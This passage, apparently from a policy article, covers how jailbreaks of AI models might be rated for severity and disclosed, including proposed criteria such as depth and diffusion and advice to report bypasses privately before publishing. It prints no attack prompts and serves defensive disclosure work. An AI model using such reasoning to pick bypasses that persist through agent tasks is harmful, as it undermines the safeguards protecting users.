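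Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies owning the scale that rates their products. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which sell access to Claude. Resilient Cyber would prefer that an independent body own it, and suggests joining the work to AIVSS, a broader scoring project at the security organisation OWASP. Its author is a founding member of AIVSS, so he has an interest in that choice, but the concern about ownership holds regardless.

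CNAS proposes different criteria: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality resembles Anthropic's breadth criterion, unlocks covers how dangerous the resulting help is, and diffusion covers how many people can get or reproduce the technique. Depth, which has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that lasts through a long conversation or agent task. A bypass that fails after the first answer may be of little use in an attack that takes an agent hundreds of steps.

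*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends that testers weigh a weakness's severity, transferability, scalability and patchability before deciding what to publish. Hosted models are easier to patch than downloadable ones, because a provider can change a classifier for every customer at once but can't recall weights that people have downloaded. A laboratory that finds a serious bypass on Bedrock can therefore report it privately, wait for the fix and then publish the success rate without the prompts.

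In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described the scale as an early draft. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on models across the industry. In the Fable 5 case, that process could have produced an independent comparison before the government decided whether to restrict the model.
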